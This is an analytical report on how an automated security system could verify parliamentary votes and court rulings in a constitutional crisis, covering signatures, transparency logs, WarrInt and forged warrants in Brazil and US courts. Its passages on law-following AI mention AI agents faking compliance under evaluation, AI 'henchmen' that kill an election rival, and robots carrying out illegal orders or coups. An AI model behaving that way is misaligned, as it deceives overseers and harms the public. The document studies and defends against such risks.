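# How an Automated System Could Verify Legislative Votes and Court Rulings in a Constitutional Crisis

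## What would a machine have to verify, and why would it rely on a vote or ruling?

Governments are starting to use artificial intelligence (AI) in military, intelligence and police work, and some lawyers and AI researchers want these systems to refuse unlawful orders. In a constitutional crisis, when branches of government dispute each other's powers, whether an order is lawful can depend on a single legislative vote or court ruling. A system that refuses unlawful orders would then have to verify that the vote or ruling took place and has legal effect. This is a problem of both computer security, because people forge documents and cut networks, and constitutional law, because a genuine document can record an invalid vote.

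Suppose an automated security system controls the doors, cameras and some patrol robots in a parliament building. At eleven at night, the interior ministry orders it to clear the building. The order has the correct credentials and cites an emergency decree. Eight minutes later, a message arrives by another route saying that parliament has just voted the order void. If the message is true and the system carries on, it removes a legislature for a ministry that no longer has the legal power to order this. But if the system stops because of a false message, anyone who can write a convincing one can switch off the building's security, including people who want to storm it.

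The message concerns an official act, meaning a legislative vote or court ruling that claims legal effect. The system's response depends on whether its designers have given it a deference rule, an instruction to change its behaviour when a legislature or court has acted. Here the rule would require a stand-down, meaning the system stops or refuses an action and does not start a new one.

### The five questions

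Before the rule can apply, the system has to settle five things:

1. Did the act occur?
2. Is the text unaltered?
3. Did the body that acted have authority over the matter?
4. Was the procedure valid?
5. Is the act still in force, or has someone since stayed, repealed or overruled it?

A yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Parliament may have voted, but someone between the chamber and the security system can still change the text, so that a resolution voiding the order from noon tomorrow arrives with the words "with immediate effect". The text may be accurate but have no legal effect, because only the lower house voted and the constitution reserves the power to both houses sitting together. Even the right body may lack a quorum, the number of members who must be present for it to act. If the quorum is 151 and only 140 members got past the police cordon, the resolution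 is invalid even though it is genuine and within parliament's powers. And a valid vote with 200 members present can lose its force by morning if the constitutional court issues a stay, which suspends it until a hearing.

The questions also call for different kinds of evidence. An act is authentic if it comes from the body named on it and its text is unaltered, and computer security has long dealt with such problems. Procedural validity (the right people, in sufficient number, by the required steps) depends on what happened in the chamber or courtroom and on the rules that applied there. Authority and continuing force depend on other documents, so a system can't establish either from the act alone. Continuing force is especially hard to verify because a system with a perfect copy of a ruling may have missed a stay issued an hour later, so it has to search for a later document that may not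 exist.

### Why designers would look to a vote or a ruling

A system that defers to legislative votes and court rulings does not have to interpret the constitution itself to decide whether an order is constitutional. Even experts disagree on such questions. In October 2025, a US federal appeals court ruled, with one judge dissenting, that President Trump had the authority to send the Oregon National Guard into Portland. Smith (2025), in *Military Neutrality Is Fidelity*, cites the case as one of several recent disputes over who decides when an order is unconstitutional.

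Relying on a vote or ruling also has practical advantages. Legislatures usually vote in the open and courts usually publish their decisions, so many witnesses can contradict a false report. A vote involves scores or hundreds of people, and anyone trying to fake or force one must deceive or coerce many of them. Most importantly, a vote or ruling normally comes from outside the chain of command. A minister who orders a building cleared has every reason to call the order lawful, so the minister's assurance is poor evidence, and a parliamentary vote provides evidence that does not depend on it.

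Some votes and rulings have these advantages more than others. A trial judge can issue an order alone, some courts sit in secret, and a government with a loyal majority can usually get the vote it wants.

### The argument over soldiers

American writers on civil-military relations have disagreed about the same choice for human soldiers. Milburn's *When Not to Obey Orders* (2019) argues that an officer's oath and professional ethics may sometimes require disobeying even a legal order. Graham Parsons, a philosopher who taught at the US Military Academy, made a similar argument in May 2025 and received two sharp replies.

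Schake (2025), in *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations*, answered that virtually nobody in the American military is qualified to identify which lawful orders corrode democracy. Soldiers who think they know better than their civilian superiors what society needs end up deciding political outcomes, which is what "praetorianism" means. The courts and the legislature are responsible for checking the executive, and the proper response to a dangerous but lawful order is to make it unlawful. Smith (2025), in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination*, added that officers should not second-guess an order when the courts and Congress have not objected to it. In the later essay on neutrality, Smith says officers must obey the executive's lawful orders, comply with the courts' injunctions and final judgments, and protect Congress's ability to meet.

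The case for leaving the judgment to others is, if anything, stronger for a machine. Its constitutional views would come from an unelected developer, and the same software might be running in every government building at once.

Parsons (2025) argues in *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too* that obedience can also be dangerous, using South Korea as an example. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which voted that night to lift the declaration. The declaration did not meet all the legal requirements, but typical soldiers could not have known this, and the army had no time for a legal review. If soldiers must obey every order that is not patently illegal, these soldiers were arguably bound to continue the assault. Parsons thinks they had a duty to refuse, and many did hold back. Parsons still leaves it to courts,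 representatives and citizens, not the army, to judge whether the government is acting constitutionally. The duty to refuse arises when those safeguards fail, and it covers only passive refusal by soldiers who accept the punishment.

In an essay on neutrality, Smith considers the same scenario in the United States, with soldiers ordered into the Capitol. Smith says the soldiers should secure the area, make sure legislators can still meet, ask for written clarification, and seek legal advice and judicial review as quickly as possible. Smith concedes that these steps may appear slow.

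Both camps agree that a soldier should stop obeying an order once a court has struck it down. They disagree about the hours before any court or legislature has acted, when a deference rule gives no guidance because there is nothing yet to defer to. If the order to clear parliament had arrived before the vote, a system that presumed every order lawful would have emptied the chamber and prevented the vote it was supposed to defer to. Designers need a separate default for that period, and a soldier's options do not all suit a machine. Schake and Smith both leave an officer free to resign, which a security system cannot do. Schake also wants the military to remain inert when the constitution is under assault, but a machine already under orders to clear a building would be disobeying them if it did nothing.

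Smith also asks Parsons what an officer who thinks an order is unconstitutional should do if the Supreme Court later upholds it or declines to take the case. A deference rule covers the first situation, since the later ruling is itself an official act. If the Court declines the case, the system can rely only on lower court decisions, and there may not be any.

Designers also can't simply copy the existing law for generals. In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, Maurer (2025) finds that military criminal law, other federal statutes and professional norms give a senior commander no clear guidance when an apparently lawful order to use force at home threatens civil liberties. Maurer, a former army lawyer, proposes a limited "safe harbor" statute that would give officers guidance and legal protection for defying such an order. A legislature could write a similar statute for machines, listing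 the votes and rulings that must stop them.

### The proposals that create the need

Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly used in the US raid against Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and to help with targeting during fighting with Iran, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought worries that as such systems replace officials and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order. Two proposals from 2025 aim to make the AI systems themselves refuse such orders.

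*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. It defines these agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. An agent that instead treats the law as a risk to manage, and breaks it when that serves its principal, is what they call an AI henchman. In one of their scenarios, a president orders a military team of AI agents to kill an election rival, and the agents hack the rival's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have a duty to refuse such an order and would have to fear prosecution, but software has no such fear. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without granting them rights, and require evidence that an agent follows the law before a government can deploy it in a sensitive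 role.

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress attach this condition to the funding for such agents. The requirement would centre on core constitutional and criminal law. They argue that law is a better constraint than a developer's ethics, partly because democratic institutions produce it and courts interpret it.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect an AI agent to find out what the law currently is by using search tools that reach the evolving body of statutes and case law, tracking changes, and consulting lawyers in hard cases. Where the law is uncertain, they weigh two methods. The agent could rely on its own legal reasoning, but this might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would decide, which ties it to a human authority but doesn't work for the many rules on the executive that are unlikely ever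 to reach a court. A deference rule is narrower than either method because it applies only after a court or legislature has made a decision. In a footnote that touches on this situation, they say a court could issue an injunction ordering a principal to keep an AI agent from acting illegally, but this would change little unless the designers had built the agent to follow such orders.

Search is a reasonable way to find a statute that has stood for years, but a poor way to learn of a vote that took place eight minutes ago. In a crisis, the official websites may also be controlled by the government whose order is in dispute. *Law-Following AI* ends with a research agenda of ten questions, none of which covers how an agent would confirm that a ruling is genuine or still in force. Two are related to the problem. One concerns the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch,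 which matters if the ministry answers parliament's vote with a legal opinion calling it void. The other concerns the possibility that a single district judge could change the law for every such agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using a randomly chosen panel of judges instead, which helps to settle which court has authority, but the agent would still need a way to recognise the panel's decision.

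O'Keefe and colleagues give an example in which a prison warden forges a note from the prison physician telling the pharmacist to withhold a prisoner's medicine. The prisoner's lawyer does not call back until the next day, too late to seek a court order, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. They use the example to show that the victim would have no legal redress if the warden were an AI. But the pharmacist, who fully intended to follow the law, also did harm because of the forged note, and a law-following agent in the same position would be just as vulnerable.

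Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises two other doubts in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. An agent may follow the wording of the law while defeating its purpose, and a capable agent may learn to look compliant under evaluation and behave otherwise once oversight weakens. A deference rule eases the first problem somewhat, since "stop if parliament votes the order void" leaves less to interpret than "obey the constitution". It doesn't help with faked compliance, because even the best evidence of a vote is useless if the system ignores it.

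Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse, but AI systems loyal to one person would remove that need. Forethought recommends rules against this in procurement contracts and in model specs, the documents that describe how a developer's AI systems should behave. The systems should follow the law and take no part in coups. No individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders would either pass through several officials or need the approval of several, "with possible judicial vetoes". Government AI should not serve partisan interests, and militaries should get their AI from several independent developers.

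One of the report's scenarios closely resembles the parliament case. A military under pressure to deploy quickly acquires robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots carry out illegal orders. A deference rule would provide part of the missing guidance.

The judicial veto is the part of Forethought's scheme that most plainly needs a verified ruling. It gets a few words in a table of candidate rules and one sentence in an appendix, and neither describes how a court would deliver its veto or how a weapon system would recognise it. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how AI systems should interpret the law when different parties make contradictory claims, and warns against training powerful systems to defer fully to any committee, including courts. Its firmest advice for ambiguous cases is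 to find as many as possible before deployment and test the systems on each. For the machine in the parliament building, those tests would have to include both genuine and forged versions of the message that arrives eight minutes after the order.

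## Can digital signatures prove that a vote or ruling is genuine?

A digital signature can prove that a text has not changed since someone signed it with a particular secret key. If parliament signs its resolutions, a forger needs parliament's key as well as a convincing message to get a fake resolution past the security system in the parliament building. Nobody can add words such as "with immediate effect" to a signed resolution on its way there without the system detecting the change. But the signature can't show how the members voted, or that they voted at all.

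### How a parliament signs and a machine checks

To sign a vote or ruling, the clerk's software first runs the file containing the final text through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit number. Changing a single comma in the text changes the number completely, and nobody has found two texts that give the same number.

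The software then combines this number, the hash, with parliament's secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to make one. The machine computes the hash of the text it received and tests whether the signature matches it. If someone altered the text on the way, the hash is different and the test fails.

The machine also has to establish whose public key it is using. It does this with a certificate, a small file in which an issuer states who holds the key, such as the clerk of the lower house, and for how long. The issuer signs the certificate with its own key. The machine checks that signature against its trust list, the stored record of the keys, offices and sources it accepts as official. Control of this list is therefore as valuable to an attacker as the signing keys.

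A signature has no reliable date, because signers can set their own clocks to any time. Parliament can send the hash to a timestamp service, which adds the time and signs the two together. A timestamp of 23:07 proves that the text existed by then, but the text might be a week old, and the vote might not have happened at that time. Timestamps matter most if someone steals parliament's key, because documents timestamped before the theft are still credible.

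After a signing key is stolen, the issuer revokes its certificate and reports this in a published list or in replies to online queries. The machine should check with the issuer before it relies on any signature. If the network is down, it must either refuse genuine documents or accept some that a thief may have signed. Web browsers mostly accept the certificate when they can't reach the issuer, which is a poor policy for a machine that controls doors and patrol robots.

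Revocation applies only to keys. If the constitutional court stays the resolution the next morning, the signature still passes every test.

### Official publications that carry signatures

The US Government Publishing Office digitally signs every bill on congress.gov, according to the findings in the *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021*, a Senate bill that never became law. Because the office signs bills whether or not they are enacted, a system that took its signature as a sign of enactment would treat any senator's proposal as law.

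The European Union's Official Journal is better evidence of legal effect because EU legislation must appear there before it can enter into force. The electronic edition, which the EU's Publications Office signs, has been the authentic version since July 2013.

Both signatures come from a publisher after the event. They show that the publishing office released the text, so a ministry that took over the office could release invented votes with valid signatures. Neither office set up its service to report a vote within eight minutes.

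### Transparency logs

Whoever holds a signing key can also put valid signatures on two contradictory texts, then send one to the newspapers and the other to the automated system. The usual defence is a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but not secretly change. Google engineers designed such logs for web certificates, and major browsers now reject certificates without proof that someone submitted them to a log.

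The log's operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, called the root, is left. The operator signs the root and publishes it with the number of entries. Changing any entry would change the root.

Suppose the log has eight entries and parliament's resolution is the third. To prove that it is there, the operator supplies three hashes: one for entry four, one covering entries one and two, and one covering entries five to eight. The machine hashes the resolution, combines the result with each of these in turn, and should arrive at the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

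A similar short proof shows that a longer log still contains all the entries of a shorter one, unaltered and in the same order. Two parties can compare signed roots and use this proof to catch an operator who shows them different versions. Suppose the operator gives the machine a log that includes the resolution and gives a newspaper one that doesn't. If both logs have 5,000 entries, their roots differ, and the operator's signatures on both are proof of cheating that anyone can check. If the newspaper's log has 5,200 entries instead, the newspaper can ask for proof that its log extends the machine's, which the operator won't be able to provide.

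This only works if the two parties compare roots, which a machine cannot do when its network is cut off. Independent organisations can countersign each root after checking that it extends the previous one. The machine could then require countersignatures from, for instance, three of five foreign universities.

A log will also accept a forgery signed with a stolen key. If someone logs a false resolution with parliament's key, parliament's staff can see the entry and protest, but by then there may be no staff left in the building. It is also easy to prove that a log contains an entry but much harder to prove that it doesn't. To confirm that no stay exists, a machine would need a complete and current copy of the log, or a log sorted by case number so that gaps show. It would also need a legal rule that no stay takes effect until the court logs it. Early logs for web certificates typically allowed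 operators up to 24 hours to publish an entry, which is far too long for this purpose.

### 151 signatures out of 300

So far parliament has had one key, probably in the clerk's care. Legislators could instead each sign with their own.

Suppose a parliament of 300 members needs an absolute majority, 151, to void an emergency decree. Each member has a secret key on a smart card, and the machine's trust list holds the 300 public keys. The clerk circulates a file with the text of the resolution, the date and a session number. The date and session number prevent anyone from reusing signatures from an identical resolution last year. Members who vote yes sign the file. The machine hashes the file once, checks each signature against the key of the member it is supposed to come from, discards duplicates and any signature whose certificate the issuer has revoked, and counts the rest. With a compact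 method such as Ed25519, each signature is 64 bytes, so all 151 take up less than 10 kilobytes.

A count of 151 proves that 151 different members' keys were used to sign exactly this text. No clerk or publisher could have invented the result alone, and a forger would have had to steal 151 keys. This is much stronger evidence than one signature from the clerk's office, but it still leaves many questions about the vote unanswered.

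The signatures don't show that the members met. The file would look the same if 151 members had signed it at home, which would not count as a vote if the constitution requires them to be present and to debate. The signatures also don't show that the members signed freely, because a card still works if a soldier forces its owner to use it.

The result also depends on who held a seat at the time. If one of the 151 resigned that afternoon, the true count is 150, exactly half, and the resolution fails. But if two seats are vacant and the law counts only filled seats, 150 out of 298 is a majority. Somebody would have to keep the machine's list of members accurate to the hour.

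Finally, other people may be able to sign with members' keys. Some members will have given their card and PIN to an assistant. A manufacturing fault in the cards could also expose all 300 keys at once, and 151 signatures would then be no stronger evidence than one.

A wide margin protects the result against a few bad signatures. If a majority requires 151, a resolution with 220 signatures still passes when 69 of them are bad, but one with exactly 151 fails if any are. Missing signatures are only weak evidence that a resolution failed. If 160 members voted yes but ten left their cards behind in the evacuation, the machine receives 150 signatures for a resolution that passed comfortably. The method also rules out secret ballots and gives the interior ministry a list of 151 opponents.

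### Why US court orders are hard to sign

Court orders present a more practical problem, at least in the United States. In *WarrInt*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Ukani, Greer and colleagues studied search warrants and similar orders that make companies such as Google and Meta hand over data. They interviewed federal agents, prosecutors, magistrate judges, clerks and company staff, and concluded that these orders have no built-in protection against forgery or alteration.

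A prosecutor drafts the warrant, and a judge signs it in ink or by placing an image of a signature on the PDF. A clerk then adds a case number and perhaps a stamp or seal, and an agent serves the result by email, fax, post or web portal. Company staff usually spend only a few minutes reviewing it. They can't call the court to check that it is genuine, because most of these orders are under seal and clerks may not discuss them. The document's appearance doesn't help much either, because each of the 94 federal districts has its own conventions, and some agents have filed screenshots of warrants that include all their open browser tabs.

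An ordinary digital signature is data attached to a file, so it is lost when someone prints the warrant. If the warrant stays digital but a clerk adds a case number or stamp after the judge signs, the hash changes and the genuine warrant fails the check, just as a forged one would. The court could sign after all the stamping, but a single later scan or fax would still break the signature.

WarrInt, the prototype that Ukani and colleagues built, signs the words on the page rather than the file. When the clerk files the order, the software uses optical character recognition to list every word and its position. It signs the list with the judge's or court's key, then adds the list and signature to the document as a page of dense barcodes that can still be read after printing. One page holds about 16 kilobytes, which was enough for every document the team tried. Ordinary QR codes would have taken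 up to five pages.

When the company receives the order, its software reads the barcodes and checks the signature. It then runs character recognition on the order, corrects for any tilt or enlargement from scanning, and draws a box around every difference between the two lists of words. A person decides which differences matter. A court stamp usually doesn't, but a new email address among the accounts to be searched does.

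Ukani and colleagues collected documents from the federal courts' public records system. They developed the software on 127 of them, from 25 district courts, and kept another 130 for evaluation. To simulate forgery, they altered account names and other identifiers. In some documents they replaced the whole identifier with random characters, and in others they changed one letter to another that recognition software often confuses with it. They checked each altered document as a digital file and again after printing and scanning.

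The software missed 3 of 640 altered identifiers. In one document it missed "agcnt" in place of "agent" in both the file and the scan, and in another it missed an "l" in place of an "i" in the scan. Both identifiers appeared twice, and the software caught the other instance each time, so every altered document still triggered a warning.

False alarms were more common. Unaltered digital files produced almost none, but scanned pages had about two each on average, and a few had dozens. Ukani and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen scanned documents that each had at least one false alarm. In 20 of them, a false alarm involved an identifier, which could lead a reviewer to reject a genuine order. In eight of those 20, the software had misread the @ sign as the letter "a".

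The 3 in 640 figure understates how hard this would be for a machine with no human reviewer. If the machine rejected every document with a discrepancy, it would reject many genuine rulings that arrived on paper, and if it allowed small discrepancies, it would have to work out which ones change the meaning. The tests altered only identifiers, but a constitutional ruling can depend on a date or the word "not". The software also ignores punctuation when it compares lines. The machine would have one advantage over the companies, though, because courts normally publish their constitutional rulings and it could compare its copy with a public one.

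WarrInt's threat model covers people, including rogue agents, who forge or alter orders and deliver them convincingly. It leaves out agents who lie to a judge to get a warrant, and judges and clerks who misuse their authority. These omissions are reasonable for a study of fraud against companies, but in a constitutional crisis insiders may be the main danger. If someone plants a false order inside the court's own system, as a hacker did in Brazil in 2023, the system may well sign it.

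Ukani and colleagues also acknowledge that until every court uses the system, a forger can imitate a court that doesn't, or leave off the barcode page. Courts could deal with this by announcing a date after which they will sign everything. They would also need certificates. The Justice Department gives every federal prosecutor a card with a certificate and keys, but the federal courts have no equivalent for judges. A machine that required signatures today could accept documents from the executive's lawyers but would have to reject judges' rulings.

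### The bill that would have made courts sign

Senators Ron Wyden, Thom Tillis and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act in July 2021. Wyden's office explained in *Wyden, Tillis and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Combat Counterfeit Court Orders* (2021) that forgers were pasting judges' signatures into false orders to set up wiretaps and take down websites. Wyden did not consider this a hard problem in technology policy.

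The bill set a slower timetable. It would have given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, two years to propose technical standards. Six years after the courts' administrative office adopted them, federal courts would have had to digitally sign all the orders the bill covered. Each federal court would also have needed a written plan for lost or stolen keys. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and ProPublica's *S.2547* (2021) lists no later major action. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

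If the bill had passed, it would have done little for a machine that has to recognise a ruling against the government, because it covered orders to outsiders, such as telephone companies, and not orders to the parties in a case. An injunction ordering the interior ministry, as a party, to leave parliament alone would not have needed a signature.

The bill also offered courts a free signing service, so that they would not have to look after their own long-term keys. The General Services Administration, an executive branch agency, would have run it. That is a sensible convenience for fighting fraud, but in a dispute between the courts and the executive, the executive would have held the courts' keys.

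### Compromised issuers and occupied buildings

Attackers can impersonate parliament without its key if they get a false certificate for a key of their own. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used that certificate to spy on the traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. The users' browsers accepted the certificate because they listed DigiNotar as a trusted issuer.

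A machine that accepts certificates from a hundred issuers is only as safe as the most careless one, so its designers should list very few, perhaps only parliament's own issuer and the courts'. Relying on very few issuers is also risky. The Dutch government used DigiNotar for its own websites, and when software makers stopped trusting the company, the government had to replace its certificates in a hurry. At the government's request, Microsoft waited a week before releasing the update that blocked DigiNotar's certificates in the Netherlands. If parliament's only issuer failed during a crisis, the machine would have to reject parliament's genuine resolutions or keep accepting possible forgeries.

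Physical control of the signing equipment matters just as much. Institutions usually keep important signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware, which stops a thief from copying them. But people who had occupied the server room and had the operators' passwords could still use the key to sign resolutions in parliament's name. Members who had escaped and held a proper vote elsewhere might be unable to sign the result.

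Parliament can reduce this risk by splitting the key into, for example, five shares held by officials in different cities, any three of whom can sign together. An attacker who occupies one building gets at most one share, although people can be coerced in any city. Individual keys for members have the same advantage, since the members in the hotel would have their cards with them.

### The warnings of December 2026

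All of this assumes that nobody can work out a secret key from the public one. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. In their joint statement, which the National Security Agency (NSA) published, the agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA the same day urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

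Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, also saw no immediate threat but said the 2030 deadline for moving the most important systems was not optional. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and NIST's post-quantum standards don't share them.

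Johnson (2026) reported on December 6 in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* that neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected methods or said whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely. Outsiders have tried to infer this from the NSA's list of methods that operators should look for. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, including Ed25519, which WarrInt's prototype uses for its signatures (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident about what the list implies, because the NSA already preferred the larger alternatives before the discoveries.

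A break of this kind would be worse for a parliament than the theft of a card. If all 300 members used the same method, an attacker could compute all their secret keys from the public trust list. No card would go missing, so nobody would know to revoke the keys. Old signatures would also become doubtful, unless a timestamp or log entry made with an unbroken method showed that they predated the attack.

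A June 2026 executive order gives the most important US government systems until 2031 to change their digital signatures, a year longer than they have to change the keys that protect communications. That schedule may change, because NIST said on December 3 that it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older standards (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

Valsorda points out that authentication is secure only once a system no longer accepts any vulnerable key, so adding new signatures is not enough. As long as the machine in the parliament building accepted the old signatures, a forger could keep using them. The machine would need a trust list that someone can update safely and a firm date on which the old keys expire.

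The replacements are also large. The smallest signature under ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard for signatures, is 2,420 bytes, so 151 of them total about 365 kilobytes. A working network can easily handle that much data, but it is harder to fit on paper. WarrInt's largest document already used 15.9 of the 16.3 kilobytes on its barcode page and would need a second page for the larger signatures.

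### What nuclear launch codes leave out

The United States has long had a system that carefully authenticates nuclear launch orders but doesn't test whether they are lawful. The president confirms their identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card known as the biscuit. The officers then send out a coded launch order, and the crews compare its codes with sealed ones from their own safes. A match shows that the order came through the proper chain of command, but the codes would also match if the strike were a war crime.

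Any legal check has to come from people. Military lawyers review the standard war plans in advance, and officers have a duty to refuse a clearly illegal order. But launch crews have minutes to act and do not know why the president gave the order. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an air force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him.

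The interior ministry's order to clear parliament also had the correct credentials. If parliament's resolution arrives with a valid signature eight minutes later, the machine has two authentic documents that contradict each other, and it can't use cryptography to determine which one has legal force.

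## How have forged or planted official documents fooled those who act on them?

Forgers have got false orders accepted by stealing a court employee's password or by sending a convincing paper order to an office that doesn't ring the judge. Both methods have been easier than breaking a digital signature, which forgers have seldom needed to do. Which checks can catch a false document depends on where it entered the system. A police officer who compares a printed warrant with the court's database will detect a forged printout, but not a false warrant that an intruder has put in the database.

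### False orders in Brazil's warrant database

On January 4, 2023, an intruder entered a warrant into Brazil's national warrant database for the arrest of Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of the Supreme Federal Court (STF). The warrant appeared to come from Moraes. ABCD Jornal's *Retirado do ar, sistema que monitora prisões será restabelecido nesta quinta-feira* includes the text, in which he orders his own arrest for bad-faith litigation, compares himself to a god of Olympus and ends with a slogan of President Lula's supporters.

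False orders to release prisoners followed. The STF counted ten in *Petição 11.626 Distrito Federal*, its August 2023 decision on the investigation. A Federal Police statement in Congresso em Foco gives the number as eleven and dates the false entries to January 4–6.

Access control failed. The intruder used stolen staff credentials to set up an account with a judge's privileges on the day of the attack. The account was not in Moraes's name, so a rule that only a judge's own account can issue that judge's orders would have stopped the warrant. Such a rule would be awkward in courts where clerks enter orders for judges.

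The National Justice Council (CNJ), which runs the database, found the problem the same day, blocked the credential and took the database offline. It expected to restore full service by 1 p.m. the next day. Publicity may have helped the CNJ respond. Walter Delgatti, the hacker who later confessed to entering the warrant, told police he had sent a draft to Carla Zambelli, a congresswoman close to former president Jair Bolsonaro. He said she leaked it to a news site and the database went offline afterward.

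The leak fits the motive that prosecutors alleged. They said that discrediting the judiciary's computers would help Zambelli discredit Brazil's electronic voting system, according to The Brazilian Report's *Details on the hacking charges against Congresswoman Carla Zambelli*. That would work only if people heard about the forgery. Someone who wanted police to carry out a false order would have written a much more ordinary one.

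The release orders were more dangerous in this respect. The police said that whoever entered them had misused judges' electronic signatures, and that only circumstances outside the intruder's control kept the orders from being carried out. That account doesn't establish whether a check worked or the authorities were lucky. Delgatti denied entering these orders and blamed another man, with whom he said he had shared a password. If this is true, a single theft of credentials let two people with different aims issue court orders.

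Restoring the database did not get rid of the intruder either. When police questioned Delgatti in June 2023, he said he had first broken into the council's systems around September 2022 and could still reach some of them. A machine that resumed accepting the council's records as soon as the database was back online would have done so too early. Delgatti also said he had failed to get the voting machines' source code because the electoral court kept it on a computer with no internet connection. The trust list of the machine in the parliament building could be protected the same way, but someone would then have to bring it each update by hand.

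Many Brazilian official documents carry a code that readers can enter on the issuing body's website to check that the document is genuine. CNJ's *Portaria Presidência N. 3* (2023), the order that opened an internal inquiry two days after the attack, has such a code. The codes protect well against altered copies, since readers can compare their copy with the original. But if an intruder puts a false order into the system behind the website, the website will confirm it as genuine.

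In May 2025 a panel of the STF unanimously sentenced Zambelli to 10 years in prison and Delgatti to 8 years and 3 months. It also ordered them to pay 2 million reais in damages, as MercoPress' *Brazil* (2025) reported. Zambelli's lawyers said the court had convicted her "without irrefutable evidence". She fled to Italy, where she is also a citizen, and in May 2026 Italy's highest court refused to extradite her.

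Moraes was one of the judges who convicted Carla Zambelli. The Italian court objected that he had been the rapporteur, had signed both the arrest warrant and the extradition request, and could be considered a victim of the crime, according to LaPresse (2026). Correio do Brasil's *Itália nega extradição de Carla Zambelli citando Moraes* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that he had violated the principle of judicial impartiality. The STF replied that the trial had respected due process, according to Correio Braziliense's *STF reage à ofensiva italiana contra Moraes* (2026). The dispute concerned how the Brazilian court had reached its judgment, not whether the judgment was authentic, so even a perfect digital signature would not have settled it.

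The same database had more false entries. Mac Cord (2026), in *Polícia mira hacker do DF em fraude no TJ-GO*, reports that police in the state of Goiás traced them to a 15-year-old, who confessed. The entries were again made with stolen staff credentials, and the council again stressed that nobody had breached the system itself. A single stolen credential was used to insert, alter and delete warrants 102 times in total. On January 20, someone used this access to enter the identity numbers of Lula and Moraes.

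The National Justice Council caught those two entries. The wider investigation began when the Goiás court's intelligence unit noticed unauthorised access and fictitious cases under two employees' credentials. Police said the scheme was also meant to cancel warrants against members of criminal gangs, but that no criminal had benefited. Such deletions are harder to notice than a false warrant for a president, because a gang member whose warrant disappears, unlike the victim of a false one, has every reason to keep quiet. The same problem would arise if someone deleted a court's stay from the record that a machine relied on.

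### The breach of the US courts' filing system

US federal courts keep their filings and orders in the electronic system CM/ECF, much of which the public can read through PACER. On August 7, 2025, the courts' administrative office acknowledged "recent escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature", according to Reuters' *US federal courts say their systems were targeted by recent cyberattacks* (2025).

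A week later, Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) described a report on the breach. The hackers had used stolen credentials and a weakness in an outdated server, and searched specifically for sealed records. Two people familiar with the matter said investigators had found evidence of a Russian state-sponsored group. The courts had hired a security firm in autumn 2024 but did not require a second proof of identity at login until around May 2025.

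Stealing sealed files can endanger informants, but a machine that relies on court records is more at risk from altered ones. CPO Magazine's *Sweeping Security Breach Hits a Federal Court Filing System* repeats an anonymous source's claim to Politico that the hackers had altered about a dozen dockets. A docket is the running list of filings and orders in a case, and a machine would read it to find out whether a ruling is still in force. The claim is second-hand and gives no details of what changed, so it is weak evidence that anyone falsified an order, but it does suggest that people who could read the records could also change them.

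A transparency log of docket entries would have exposed such changes, but not a false new entry made with a clerk's password.

The courts' response made their records harder to consult. Some courts told lawyers to file sealed documents on paper. More than 20 announced that they were ending all electronic access to sealed documents, according to Bloomberg's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack*. Court Watch found that clerks had replaced sealed documents in PACER with a one-page notice telling readers to contact the court. When judges later unsealed some of the files, the notices stayed. After a reporter contacted clerks' offices in a dozen districts, the clerk restored the proper document in half of the instances.

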